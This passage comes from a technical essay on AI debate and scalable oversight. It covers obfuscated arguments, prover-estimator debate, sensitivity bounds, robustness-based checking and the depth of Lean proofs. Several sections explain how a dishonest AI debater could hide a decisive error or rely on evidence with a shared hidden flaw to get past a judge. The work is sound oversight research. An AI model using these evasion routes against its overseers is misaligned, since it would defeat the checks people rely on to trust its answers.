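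The recipe needs claims that seem 50% likely to both debaters, and these may be hard to find. In 2025 Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for every proposition, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized. In translation, for example, a lie might soon contradict itself.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also distinguishes factoring from ordinary tasks, such as finding the best product of some kind. In those tasks, more work often improves the answer gradually, so Bob can win if he has more time. Factoring allows almost no partial progress between having no idea and knowing a factor. It may be possible to show that such gaps occur only in problems with some special structure that a protocol could exploit.

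The premise also depends on how evenly matched the debaters are. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models. Bob should also be able to see Alice's context or her reasoning. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Bob may be unable to counter her arguments. The judge is then no better off than if neither debater could find the flaw, even though Alice knows where it is.

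### Barnes and Irving on newer protocols

In the prover-estimator protocol, Bob only assigns probabilities to Alice's claims, and Alice has to show where those probabilities are wrong. An obfuscated argument therefore fails, because Alice can't find the flaw either. The paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, suggests that this solves the problem.

Barnes praised the technical work in June 2025 but called the title a bit misleading. Barnes argued that the result shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. Irving, a co-author, agreed. The paper's July 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

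Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, questioned Barnes's view, arguing that the new protocol shows obfuscation need not threaten soundness, because Bob can defeat a wrong answer without finding the flaw. Pfau saw the remaining problem as one of completeness, since an honest AI may be unable to win with a correct answer. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem. A judge can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the 2020 post was about how to accept the honest ones, and Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the post's examples.

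When asked what kind of claim might lack a suitable argument, Barnes said the 2025 definition of stability seemed to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof in which every step must be right. A longer argument can make up for this if it supplies enough independent evidence. Barnes considered the key factor to be how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is lying. Irving added that Alice must also know the correct answers to her own subclaims. Otherwise she could use mathematical tricks to rewrite almost any problem so that plenty of independent evidence exists, even if nobody can compute it.

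They also agreed that the question needs better experiments. Irving said that later studies of scalable oversight had too little statistical power to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a standard of very high reliability instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains in its 2026 version that the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims could overturn them, so the protocol rejects both. An honest AI whose only argument is a long chain in which every step must hold would lose, even if every step is correct.

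## How strongly a conclusion depends on single claims

Sensitivity, written ρ, measures how strongly a conclusion depends on single claims. In a chain of 99 steps that must all hold, a single mistake overturns the conclusion. But if 66 of 99 studies support a drug, 16 of those 66 could turn out to be worthless and a majority of the 99 would still support it.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and answers yes or no to each. A rule that everyone knows combines her answers into an answer to the main claim. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing Alice's answers would reverse the result. In the chain, each step is a sensitive block by itself. In the vote, a block has to include at least 17 of the 66 favourable studies.

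Sensitivity is roughly the number of separate ways to overturn the conclusion, with overlapping blocks counting only in part. The exact definition is a linear program, which looks for the largest or smallest value of a sum under limits that are also sums. Each sensitive block B receives a weight w(B) of at least zero, and the blocks that contain any one subclaim may weigh at most 1 together:

ρ = max Σ w(B), where for every subclaim i, the weights of all blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

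Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which here has the same optimal value. The dual gives each subclaim i a weight t(i) of at least zero, and requires every sensitive block to weigh at least 1:

ρ = min Σ t(i), where for every sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1.

Complexity theorists call this value fractional block sensitivity. The total of any valid weighting of the blocks is a lower bound on ρ, and the total of any valid weighting of the subclaims is an upper bound. If a block weighting and a subclaim weighting have the same total, that total is exactly ρ.

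For the vote, give each of the 66 favourable studies a weight of 1/17 and the others zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 favourable studies, so it weighs at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the other direction, spread weight evenly over all sets of 17 favourable studies until each study has reached its limit of 1. Each set contains 17 studies, so the total weight of the sets is again 66/17. (With exactly two-thirds in favour and a very large number of studies, the value is 4.)

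If only 50 of the 99 studies are favourable, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, and ρ is 50. If all q claims must hold and Alice says they do, ρ is q.

| Alice's answers | Wrong answers needed to overturn the claim | ρ | Chance that one random check finds a lie, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 studies in favour | 50 | 1.98 | at least 51% |
| 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
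| 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All of q claims hold | 1 | q | at least 1/q |

The last column assumes the check picks at random from the claims Alice says are true. The chance is always at least 1/ρ. Alice can lower ρ by overstating her support, but then she has to tell more lies, and each lie is easier to hit.

Sensitivity also depends on which side Alice takes. If she says that a conjunction fails because one named claim is false, only that claim matters, and ρ is 1. The same is true if the rule uses only the largest of the 99 studies. One mistake can still overturn the conclusion, but the opponent knows where to look for it.

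### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines the same condition in terms of probabilities and calls it ρ-stability. The condition holds if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the 2025 definition involving the difference between marginal and conditional probabilities. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true, and its conditional probability is its chance of being true given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition limits the marginal probabilities.

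Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers to the subclaims.
4. The rules draw one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and work out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
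5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's marginal probability for it.
6. At a leaf, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. To see why, suppose that a true claim rests on two subclaims that must both hold, so ρ is 2. Bob gives the claim a 20% probability, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob then admits that both subclaims are certain, he contradicts his earlier estimate by 80 percentage points, and Alice wins the payout.

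To stay consistent, Bob must assign only 20% to both subclaims being true. He can hide this best by assigning 40% to each of the two combinations with one false subclaim. Each subclaim's marginal probability is then 60%, so Bob's error on it is 40 points instead of 80. But the stakes have doubled, so Alice can still win as much by continuing with either subclaim.

If an honest Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and every split is ρ-stable, her average payoff is therefore at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Most of this payoff comes from a small opening reward, which she receives when a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

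If Alice is dishonest, Bob only needs to give probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. Suppose she has hidden one false subclaim among q, and neither of them knows which one it is. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. Alice probably continues with a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 1/q. If she does the same again, he is off by at most 1/q², so she gains very little.

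For every strategy of Alice's, the theorem guarantees a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most her rate of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a margin η. Bob is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question, and each gate may consult Alice. The size is exponential in q because Bob has to represent all 2^q combinations. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for q = 2 and about 10.7 billion for q = 10. For a single split into 99 studies it is more than 10^91, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a Bob of practical size for the kind of vote that makes ρ small.

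The margin also has to be smaller than the honest payoff, or a dishonest Alice could earn just as much. The last column of this table sets η equal to the honest payoff, which is already too generous, and leaves out n and the unknown constant:

| q | ρ | d | Honest payoff | q · 2^(3q) · d²/η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 | 5.4 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 6.3 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 1/4,194,304 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

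These are upper bounds, and a trained Bob might manage with much less. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to train him. It starts with all combinations equally likely and corrects Bob's probabilities whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, but each one requires the true answers, so nobody can carry out the procedure.

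Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to play Alice and Bob on questions about long passages of text, with larger models as the judge. Bob learned from every round of training and Alice from every fifth, so that Bob could adapt to her. The two settled on strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no information, and they did not become more truthful.

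Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that small scale alone doesn't explain it. But before training, the model playing Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about the performance of much stronger models.

### Rejecting oversensitive splits

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim and answers every subclaim, and her answers must imply the answer she has already given to the claim. Bob then solves the dual linear program for her split. If the sensitivity is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights t(i), and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d levels, the judge settles the last subclaim picked.

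Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. The proof that he still has a fair chance of catching a lie is short:

1. Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly.
2. Reversing her answers on B makes all of them correct, and correct answers imply the correct result. B is therefore a sensitive block.
3. The dual weights in B add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob picks a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.
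4. If he does, Alice's answer to the new claim is also wrong, and the same argument applies one level down.

With probability at least ρ^(−d), the debate reaches a leaf after d levels that Alice has answered wrongly, and the judge rejects her answer. If she breaks a rule on the way, she loses sooner.

With 99 studies per split and three levels, the tree has 99^3 = 970,299 leaves. At ρ = 4, each debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4^3 = 1/64, so 191 debates give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. That is far fewer than visiting every leaf, but the number of debates needed still grows quickly with depth. At ten levels, 4^10 is 1,048,576, so Bob needs about a million debates for a good chance and about 3.1 million for a 95% chance.

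This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's and soundness holds only on average over many questions. In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and a lie on any single question could be exposed.

The theorem assumes, though, that an honest Alice answers every subclaim correctly. If the judge instead disagreed with her on 1% of the leaves that Bob reaches, she would lose at least one of 191 debates about 85% of the time, so the judge could no longer reject her after a single loss. Counting losses would not help much, because a liar might lose only 1.6% of the debates at three levels, and about one in a million at ten. ρ is supposed to be small when the evidence calls for fuzzy judgment, but Alice is also least likely to predict the judge perfectly in those cases.

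### The minimum for black-box judgment

Bob can't do much better if he learns about human judgment only by asking questions or predicting the answers. For their lower bound, Li and colleagues give the checker every advantage. Bob is honest, he and the judge work as one, and they see the whole tree from the start. Every leaf asks a different question. (If all the leaves asked the same question, one answer would settle everything.)

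Suppose a split has sensitivity ρ. If we choose a sensitive block at random, in proportion to its weight from the first linear program, each subclaim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in that block. So however the checker divides its attention among the subclaims, some sensitive block receives at most a 1/ρ share of that attention.

Alice can hide her errors in such a block. Each subclaim in it has its own split, which contains another neglected block, and so on down to the leaves. After d levels, some set of leaves receives at most ρ^(−d) of the checker's attention, yet reversing their answers overturns the main claim. A checker that asks m questions detects the reversal with probability at most m · ρ^(−d).

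To be right at least 95% of the time, it therefore needs at least 0.9 · ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4, that is 58 questions for d = 3 and about 944,000 for d = 10. Bob can answer some of these by predicting what the judge would say, so this is a minimum on the computation that debate needs, and a person might still have to settle only one leaf.

### Checking without an opponent

Debate needs an opponent who is about as capable as Alice and willing to oppose her. Chen and colleagues remove the opponent but require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. One changed answer may alter which questions come later, so the definition requires recalculating those questions before changing any more answers.

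Their most efficient protocol has three steps:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and records every question to the judge with its answer. It sends the judge a hash of the record, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
2. Using an established cryptographic method, it proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and checks them personally.

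If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the judge misses all of them with probability at most e^(−2), or about 13.5%. If fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is still right. At ε = 1%, the judge checks 200 entries, whether the record contains ten thousand or a billion. Checking 600 lowers the chance of a miss to about 0.24%.

The cryptography protects only against an AI with limited computing power. A second protocol works against an AI with unlimited power, but its number of checks also grows with the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues also show that a single question is enough if the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. This suits a database better than a person, because a database has a standard conversion into such a polynomial.

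Robustness is a stricter condition than low sensitivity. Li and colleagues point out that if a computation's result stays the same when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, its sensitivity is at most about 1/ε, because giving every answer the same weight satisfies the dual program. For the vote with 66 favourable studies, equal weights give 99/17, or about 5.8. Ignoring the 33 unfavourable studies lowers this to 3.9. A rule that follows only the largest study has a sensitivity of 1, but one wrong answer in 99 can change its result.

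Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This works against random mistakes but does little against an AI that chooses where to lie, because more votes per claim do not raise the fraction of wrong answers needed to overturn the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims all being true. If the judge asks one person about each claim, one changed answer in ten overturns the conclusion. With five people per claim, three changed answers in 50 are enough, or 6%. With 101 people per claim, it takes 51 in 1,010, or about 5%.

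The judge also needs an exact description of the procedure before the check begins, whereas Alice can invent the tree during the debate. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that nobody knows how to specify.

### When the evidence shares a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a similar use of voting, in which an AI with a sensitive argument can support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and the majority decides whether the subclaim is accepted. If each piece has a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of 15 independent pieces is wrong about 0.003% of the time.

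Without voting, stability is needed only so that an honest AI can win. Once an AI uses voting to achieve stability, the protection against false answers also depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check.

A short post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, examines what happens when all the pieces rely on the same hidden assumption. The author is 14 and says that no expert has checked the argument, but the basic example is easy to verify. The pieces all fail together, like the two transit estimates based on one passenger forecast. If the assumption is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, whether there are 15 pieces or 15 million, and inspecting any one piece reveals nothing unusual.

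Even a weak correlation between pieces of evidence also limits how much adding more can help. In terms of variance, m pieces with pairwise correlation c are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1) · c) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/c. With a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces.

If only the error rate of each piece is fixed, a partial failure can do more damage than everything failing together, which the post presents as the worst case for a given correlation. Suppose 99 pieces all favour a claim, and 19.8% of the time a hidden flaw makes a random 50 of them wrong. Each piece is then wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 19.8% of the time. This equals ρ · ε, since a unanimous vote of 99 has a sensitivity ρ of 1.98 and the error rate ε is 10%. The definition of sensitivity therefore already allows for the worst correlation, and an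 AI needs independence only to claim a risk lower than ρ · ε.

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the judge can recognize the flaw. Suppose the 66 favourable studies all used the same corrupted data. If the corruption is visible in each study, Bob catches Alice with the first one he picks. If each study looks sound on its own, the judge accepts whichever one Bob picks, and further debates don't change the outcome. Alice's split has a sensitivity of 3.9 in both cases.

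### Whether real arguments have low sensitivity

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* expects ρ to be a small constant where many uncertain pieces of evidence add up, as in empirical science and legal arguments. It expects the opposite for mathematical proofs and proposes that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the rest. For software, it suggests that Alice could supply enough tests that the case for her code doesn't depend on any one of them.

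Li and colleagues think a limit on sensitivity is natural for claims that involve fuzzy judgment, because an argument whose conclusion depends on every such judgment deserves suspicion anyway. This is a good reason to reject the argument, but it doesn't show that a better one exists.

The example of the 99 studies also covers only one level of the tree. The judge has to accept that a study is correct before counting it, and that may require its measurements, data cleaning and statistics all to be right. When levels differ in sensitivity, the same proof gives a catch probability of 1 divided by the product of the sensitivities. If each study depends on 20 decisions, and each decision on 20 details, that product is 4 × 20 × 20 = 1,600, compared with 64 for three levels of sensitivity 4. A limit of ρ = 4 would rule out the second and third splits.

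The social science project that motivates the protocol has this problem. Reporting only the most surprising subgroup statistic invalidates the result, even if the AI made every other decision carefully. The claim that the project contains no such misstep is a conjunction, so a single misstep makes it false.

The value at the top level is low partly because the rule follows the majority of published studies, so an error in a single claim rarely changes the conclusion. But the majority can be wrong, for example if journals seldom publish studies that find no effect. A stricter rule might be more accurate and also more sensitive to single claims.

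No published study appears to have measured ρ on real arguments. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* does the same for stability in messy, informal debates. Guan and Hou approximated stability by checking each leaf several times and taking a majority vote. This makes the judge's answers more reliable, but it doesn't change how strongly the claims above the leaves depend on those answers.

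The closest evidence is two honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published, in which the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf. This suggests that a conclusion can depend heavily on single claims, but both arguments are unfinished and about physics puzzles.

Researchers could measure this dependence directly by asking experts to write out argument trees for conclusions they trust, stating the rule at each split, and solving the linear program. As with the other parameters, the results would only be upper limits.

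### Sensitivity and the five tests

Sensitivity, ρ, has an exact definition once the split, the answers and the rule are fixed. Alice can change its value by regrouping her claims, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the work. A conjunction of 1,024 steps has ρ = 1,024 with one level and ρ = 2 with ten, but ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, is 1,024 in both cases.

A small ρ keeps the amount of checking low only if the tree is also shallow. With q = 99 and ρ = 4, the number of debates grows roughly as the number of leaves to the power 0.3. This greatly reduces the work, but the work still increases with the size of the argument, so a small ρ alone does not give the kind of guarantee that fixed-parameter tractability does.

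Whether real outputs have small values is unknown, but a value is comparatively easy to confirm. Bob needs only the rule and Alice's answers, and doesn't have to know whether the answers are true. The calculation for a majority vote takes one division. An arbitrary rule may require him to consider up to 2^q sets of subclaims, which is manageable for q = 10 but not for q = 99. The judge still has to decide whether the rule is sound.

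A limit on ρ stops a dishonest AI from hiding a single decisive error among many subclaims. The AI can still propose a rule that is too forgiving, or gather evidence that shares a flaw the judge can't see in any one piece.

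## How deep proofs are and what reusing lemmas changes

One false step can invalidate a mathematical proof, yet mathematicians routinely build on thousands of earlier results. They can do so partly because they prove a lemma once and then cite it wherever they need it.

The proof depth of a theorem is the number of results in the longest chain from the foundations to the theorem, where each result rests on the one before. Proof length is the number of steps or symbols in the proof. If 1,024 steps each rest on the one before, the length and the proof depth are both 1,024. If a conclusion combines 1,024 facts that each follow directly from the foundations, the length is about the same but the proof depth is 2. Decomposition depth depends on how a debater splits the claim for a judge, so the chain of 1,024 steps can have a decomposition depth of 10.

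An argument tree also cannot share a lemma. If a proof uses a lemma 50 times, the tree contains 50 copies of it, each with its own subclaims. The proof itself is a graph in which the lemma appears once, with 50 links to it.

### A proof that doubles with every lemma

Suppose that whenever domino x falls, domino x + 1 falls too. Lemma 1 applies this rule twice, to show that domino x + 2 falls. Lemma 2 applies Lemma 1 twice and gets to x + 4. Lemma n gets to x + 2^n, but a proof without lemmas has to apply the original rule 2^n times:

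| Lemmas (n) | Citations in the written proof | Steps without lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 80 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 345 | 690 | about 7 × 10^103 |

Unfolding a proof means replacing every citation with a full copy of the proof it cites. The longest chain stays the same, so the depth does not change, but the size can grow exponentially.

Reuse also reduces the work of checking. In the unfolded domino proof, every leaf applies the same rule, so one judgment covers them all. The minimum of about ρ^d questions that Li, Xun and colleagues proved for debate therefore doesn't apply. If one of 40 lemmas has a faulty proof, checking a lemma at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding it, even though the unfolded proof has a trillion steps.

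### What happens without lemmas

In logic, a cut is a step that proves a lemma and then uses it. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every proof in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", has a version without cuts. But according to *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, some theorems of propositional logic, which has only "and", "or" and "not", need exponentially longer proofs without cuts. In first-order logic the increase in length can be "non-elementary", which means faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials.

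A function is elementary if it never exceeds a tower of exponentials of some fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^n)). A tower of just five 2s equals 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov each found sequences of theorems whose shortest cut-free proofs grow faster in length than every such tower. With cuts, the proofs stay within an elementary bound, according to the restatement of the result in *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026).

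Growth is faster here than in the domino example because a lemma can be much more general than the theorem it helps to prove. Each domino lemma turns a jump of length r into one of length 2r, while a lemma that combines "for all" and "there exists" can turn the same jump into one of length 2^r.

If an oversight scheme made an AI write out every lemma in full each time it was used, an honest proof could become too long to write. The circuit protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this because Alice writes each gate's output once, and any number of later gates can use it.

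### Written and unfolded length in Mathlib

Lean's Mathlib library shows how much real proofs gain from reuse. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, built a graph of 463,661 items, mostly theorems and definitions, and counted how often each one refers to others. An item's written length is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in its source text. Its unfolded length is the number of references left after expanding everything until only objects built into Lean remain. If item u refers w₁ times to v₁, w₂ times to v₂ and so on, then

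unfolded(u) = w₁ · unfolded(v₁) + w₂ · unfolded(v₂) + …

For example, the lemma that "A and B" implies B contains seven references, all to built-in objects, so its unfolded length is 7. An item that cites this lemma twice and nothing else has an unfolded length of 14.

The median written length stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens across depths from 0 to 300, while the median unfolded length roughly doubles with each level, as in the domino example. The longest item, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unfolds to about 10^104 symbols. The fact that zero is infinitesimal takes eight tokens to write but unfolds to about 3.6 × 10^31 symbols.

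Written proofs stay about the same length as depth increases, partly because authors usually split a proof into lemmas when it gets too long. A reader who accepts the cited results therefore has about as much text to check in a deep item as in a shallow one.

### Why two studies found different depths

In their network study of Mathlib, Li, Peng and colleagues found a depth of only 84 for declarations, compared with about 300 in the study by Aksenov and colleagues. The two graphs differ in several ways:

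| | Aksenov and colleagues | Li, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Mathlib | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| Items | 463,661 | 308,129 |
| References counted | In statements and proofs | In statements and proofs |
| Lean's built-in library | Depth 0 | Ordinary items with their own depth |
| Circular references | About 60 pairs, each merged into one item | 4,713 pairs, between types and their constructors |
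| Greatest depth | About 300 | 84 |

The later version and the treatment of the built-in library should both make the second graph deeper, so neither explains the gap. Missing items could explain it, because if A cites a helper B and B cites C, leaving out B breaks the chain from A to C. Li, Peng and colleagues count 499,732 constants in Mathlib, so their graph leaves out more than a third of them.

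The circular pairs may also matter. A graph with loops has no longest chain until someone merges or cuts the loops. Li, Peng and colleagues call their graph "nearly acyclic" but treat it as fully acyclic when they count its levels. Running one method on both sets of data would show how much each difference contributes.

The same study found a depth of 153 for files, measured by which files import which. Files can form longer chains than the results inside them, because an import brings in a whole file. If a theorem in file C uses one result from file B, and a different result in B uses one from file A, the files form a chain of three, but no chain of results is longer than two.

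Li, Peng and colleagues conclude that the way people organize mathematics is deeper than its logic. That conclusion depends on their depth of 84 for declarations. If the depth is closer to 300, the logic is deeper.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Lean processes items in order, and each may cite only items that came before it. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) defines the dependency closure of a result as everything Lean must have checked in order to accept it. Lean checks each item in the closure once and afterward relies on its statement. The work therefore depends on how much there is to check in the closure, and hardly at all on its depth. (Depth can still cause delays, because files on one import chain have to compile one after another.)

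A reader can also accept a lemma without studying its proof, but someone who wants to understand fully why a theorem is true has to study every result in the chain. At one hour per result, a chain of 300 results takes seven and a half 40-hour weeks. Helpers can study other branches, but they can't shorten this time, because understanding each result in the chain requires understanding the one before it.

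A judge who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can let Lean check the proof, but still has to decide whether the formal statement has the intended meaning.

### FormaTheoria

A 2026 project shows how deep AI-written proofs can be. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in hundreds of papers and books. One gap remained for more than 20 years after they announced the proof.

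*FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds the relevant literature, translates it into Lean and proves the results. In about seven months, the system produced more than 994,000 lines covering major parts of the classification. People stepped in when the agents couldn't resolve a problem.

One of the final results, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, rests on a graph of 30,298 declarations with 186,187 links, leaving out Mathlib. Most of the graph is shallow:

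| Position in the graph | Depth |
|---|---|
| Median | 2 |
| 90th percentile | 38 |
| 95th percentile | 169 |
| 99th percentile | 378 |
| Bender–Suzuki theorem | 458 |

The Feit–Thompson theorem, an earlier milestone of the classification, has depth 430. These depths count only the project's own declarations, so a declaration that relies only on Mathlib has depth 0. With Mathlib included, the closure of the Bender–Suzuki theorem has 74,922 declarations, which Lean can handle.

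Depth does make such a proof harder to write. Levels 342 to 360 each contain only one declaration, so the agents had little work to share there. In a test on another theorem, running up to ten agents at once cut the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3, a factor of 4.2. The longest run lasted 9.17 days and used 3.5 billion tokens. The agent had to compress its working context 606 times, so it depended on summaries of its own earlier work.

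People had already formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem in Rocq, another proof language, in 40,549 lines. The AI's version has 626,021. Nie and colleagues point out that the languages and their libraries differ, so the ratio of about 15 does not measure effort or quality. The AI also split the material differently, writing 80 times as many declarations in one section. The depth of 430 is therefore specific to this proof, and another proof of the same theorem might be much shallower.

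Lean did not catch every mistake. In one translated theorem, the agents had put the intended conclusion among the assumptions, which made the proof trivial. The mistake was discovered only when a later proof couldn't use the result.

For the Feit–Thompson theorem, a program compared the final result with an independently written statement that uses only terms from Mathlib. It also confirmed that the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A judge who trusts this check can ignore what the intermediate declarations mean, because a mistranslated lemma might be useless but can't make the final theorem false.

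### Whether human mathematics is the compressible part

Aksenov and colleagues distinguish formal mathematics, which includes every valid deduction, from human mathematics, the tiny part that people discover and value. They argue more broadly from their measurements that human mathematics is the part that layers of definitions and lemmas can compress.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) illustrates how fast formal mathematics grows. Its example starts with k true statements, joins every pair with "and", and repeats this with the new statements. Ignoring small factors, this gives k² statements after one round, k⁴ after two and k^(2^j) after j. With k = 10, five rounds give 10^32 statements, hardly any of which are worth reading.

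Aksenov and colleagues compare two simple models of compression. In the first, order doesn't matter, as in counting. With names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, any number below a million takes at most 54 symbols, instead of up to 999,999 ones. In the second, order matters, as in a string of letters. Even with names for a million different pieces, some strings of a million zeros and ones take about 50,000 names to write, because there are 2^1,000,000 such strings and too few shorter combinations of names to cover them all. Mathlib's written length stays flat while its unfolded length grows exponentially, which fits the first model much better.

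This is only weak evidence for the thesis. Any library would show the same pattern if its contributors kept each item short and built it on a few recent ones. Mathlib's contributors also chose what to include, so we can't tell from it whether important theorems lie outside the compressible part. The researchers have not identified which items in Mathlib correspond to the named powers of ten.

There are stronger reasons to think that much of formal mathematics resists compression. Complexity theorists believe that for typical large logical formulas with no solution, even the shortest proofs that no solution exists are exponentially long. Aksenov and colleagues base this on the assumption that P ≠ NP. The relevant assumption is the stronger NP ≠ coNP, and even that rules out short proofs only for some formulas, not for typical ones.

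### Whether AI proofs have to be compressible

An AI has to write its proof down, so it can't use a proof of 10^104 symbols unless lemmas make it much shorter. But an AI can write far more than a person would want to read, and Lean accepts a valid proof even if it is repetitive.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared Mathlib with 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. The study calculated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece only once, and how much of this saving the proof already achieved:

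| | OpenAI's proofs | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible saving achieved | 31% | 73% |
| The same, for proofs that use no automation | 55% | 86% |
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without | 40% | 13% |

Lemmas can shorten a proof enormously, but in 40% of OpenAI's proofs the intermediate claims make the proof longer. When Aryal set automation aside, OpenAI's proofs had no more room for compression than Mathlib's, so they are not inherently more repetitive. The AI seems to leave out useful lemmas, which a later rewrite might add.

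Aksenov and colleagues suggest guiding AI agents toward areas where definitions shorten statements and proofs the most. That might keep AI mathematics closer to what people can follow, but rewarding an agent only for proofs that Lean accepts gives it no incentive to work in those areas.

### Proof depth and the five tests

Proof depth is exactly defined once the graph is fixed, but for nearly the same library it can be 84 or about 300, depending on the graph chosen. A program can confirm the value in one pass through the graph.

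As with decomposition depth, a small value doesn't make a proof easy to check, because a shallow proof can still rest on a million facts. A deep proof can also be easy to check if a program can check every step. But depth becomes a serious problem in a debate that goes down the chain of lemmas one at a time. If every claim depends on two others and the opponent has to guess which one is false, the chance of following an error down 458 levels is about 1 in 7 × 10^137.

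In practice, proof depth is small for most results but large for the most important ones. It also tends to grow as mathematicians build on earlier work, so we shouldn't expect it to stay below a fixed limit.

An AI could also easily meet a depth limit in an unhelpful way, by using fewer lemmas and citing each one more often. The 40 domino lemmas need 80 citations. The same result needs 160 citations at depth 10, 4,096 at depth 4, about 2.1 million at depth 2 and 1.1 trillion at depth 1. In this example, a moderate limit adds few citations, but a strict one makes the proof too long to write.

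Reusing a lemma is also safe only if it means the same thing each time. Lean guarantees this, but ordinary writing doesn't. The FormaTheoria agents found that two books on the Feit–Thompson theorem defined the same kind of subgroup differently, and had to prove the definitions equivalent. They also found counterexamples to a theorem as printed in a standard textbook, which had put a factor in the wrong condition. In a contract or research report, a claim that is true where it first appears may be false in a later passage that relies on it, and no program checks whether its meaning has changed.

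## What recent AI outputs show

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical conjectures. One result is a set of formulas that a student could check, and another is a 17-million-line proof that nobody is likely to read in full. These results are a good test for the structural parameters because hardly anyone who has to accept or reject them could have produced them.

### A counterexample that is easy to check

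On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Monash Lens used the post's wording as the title of an article, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

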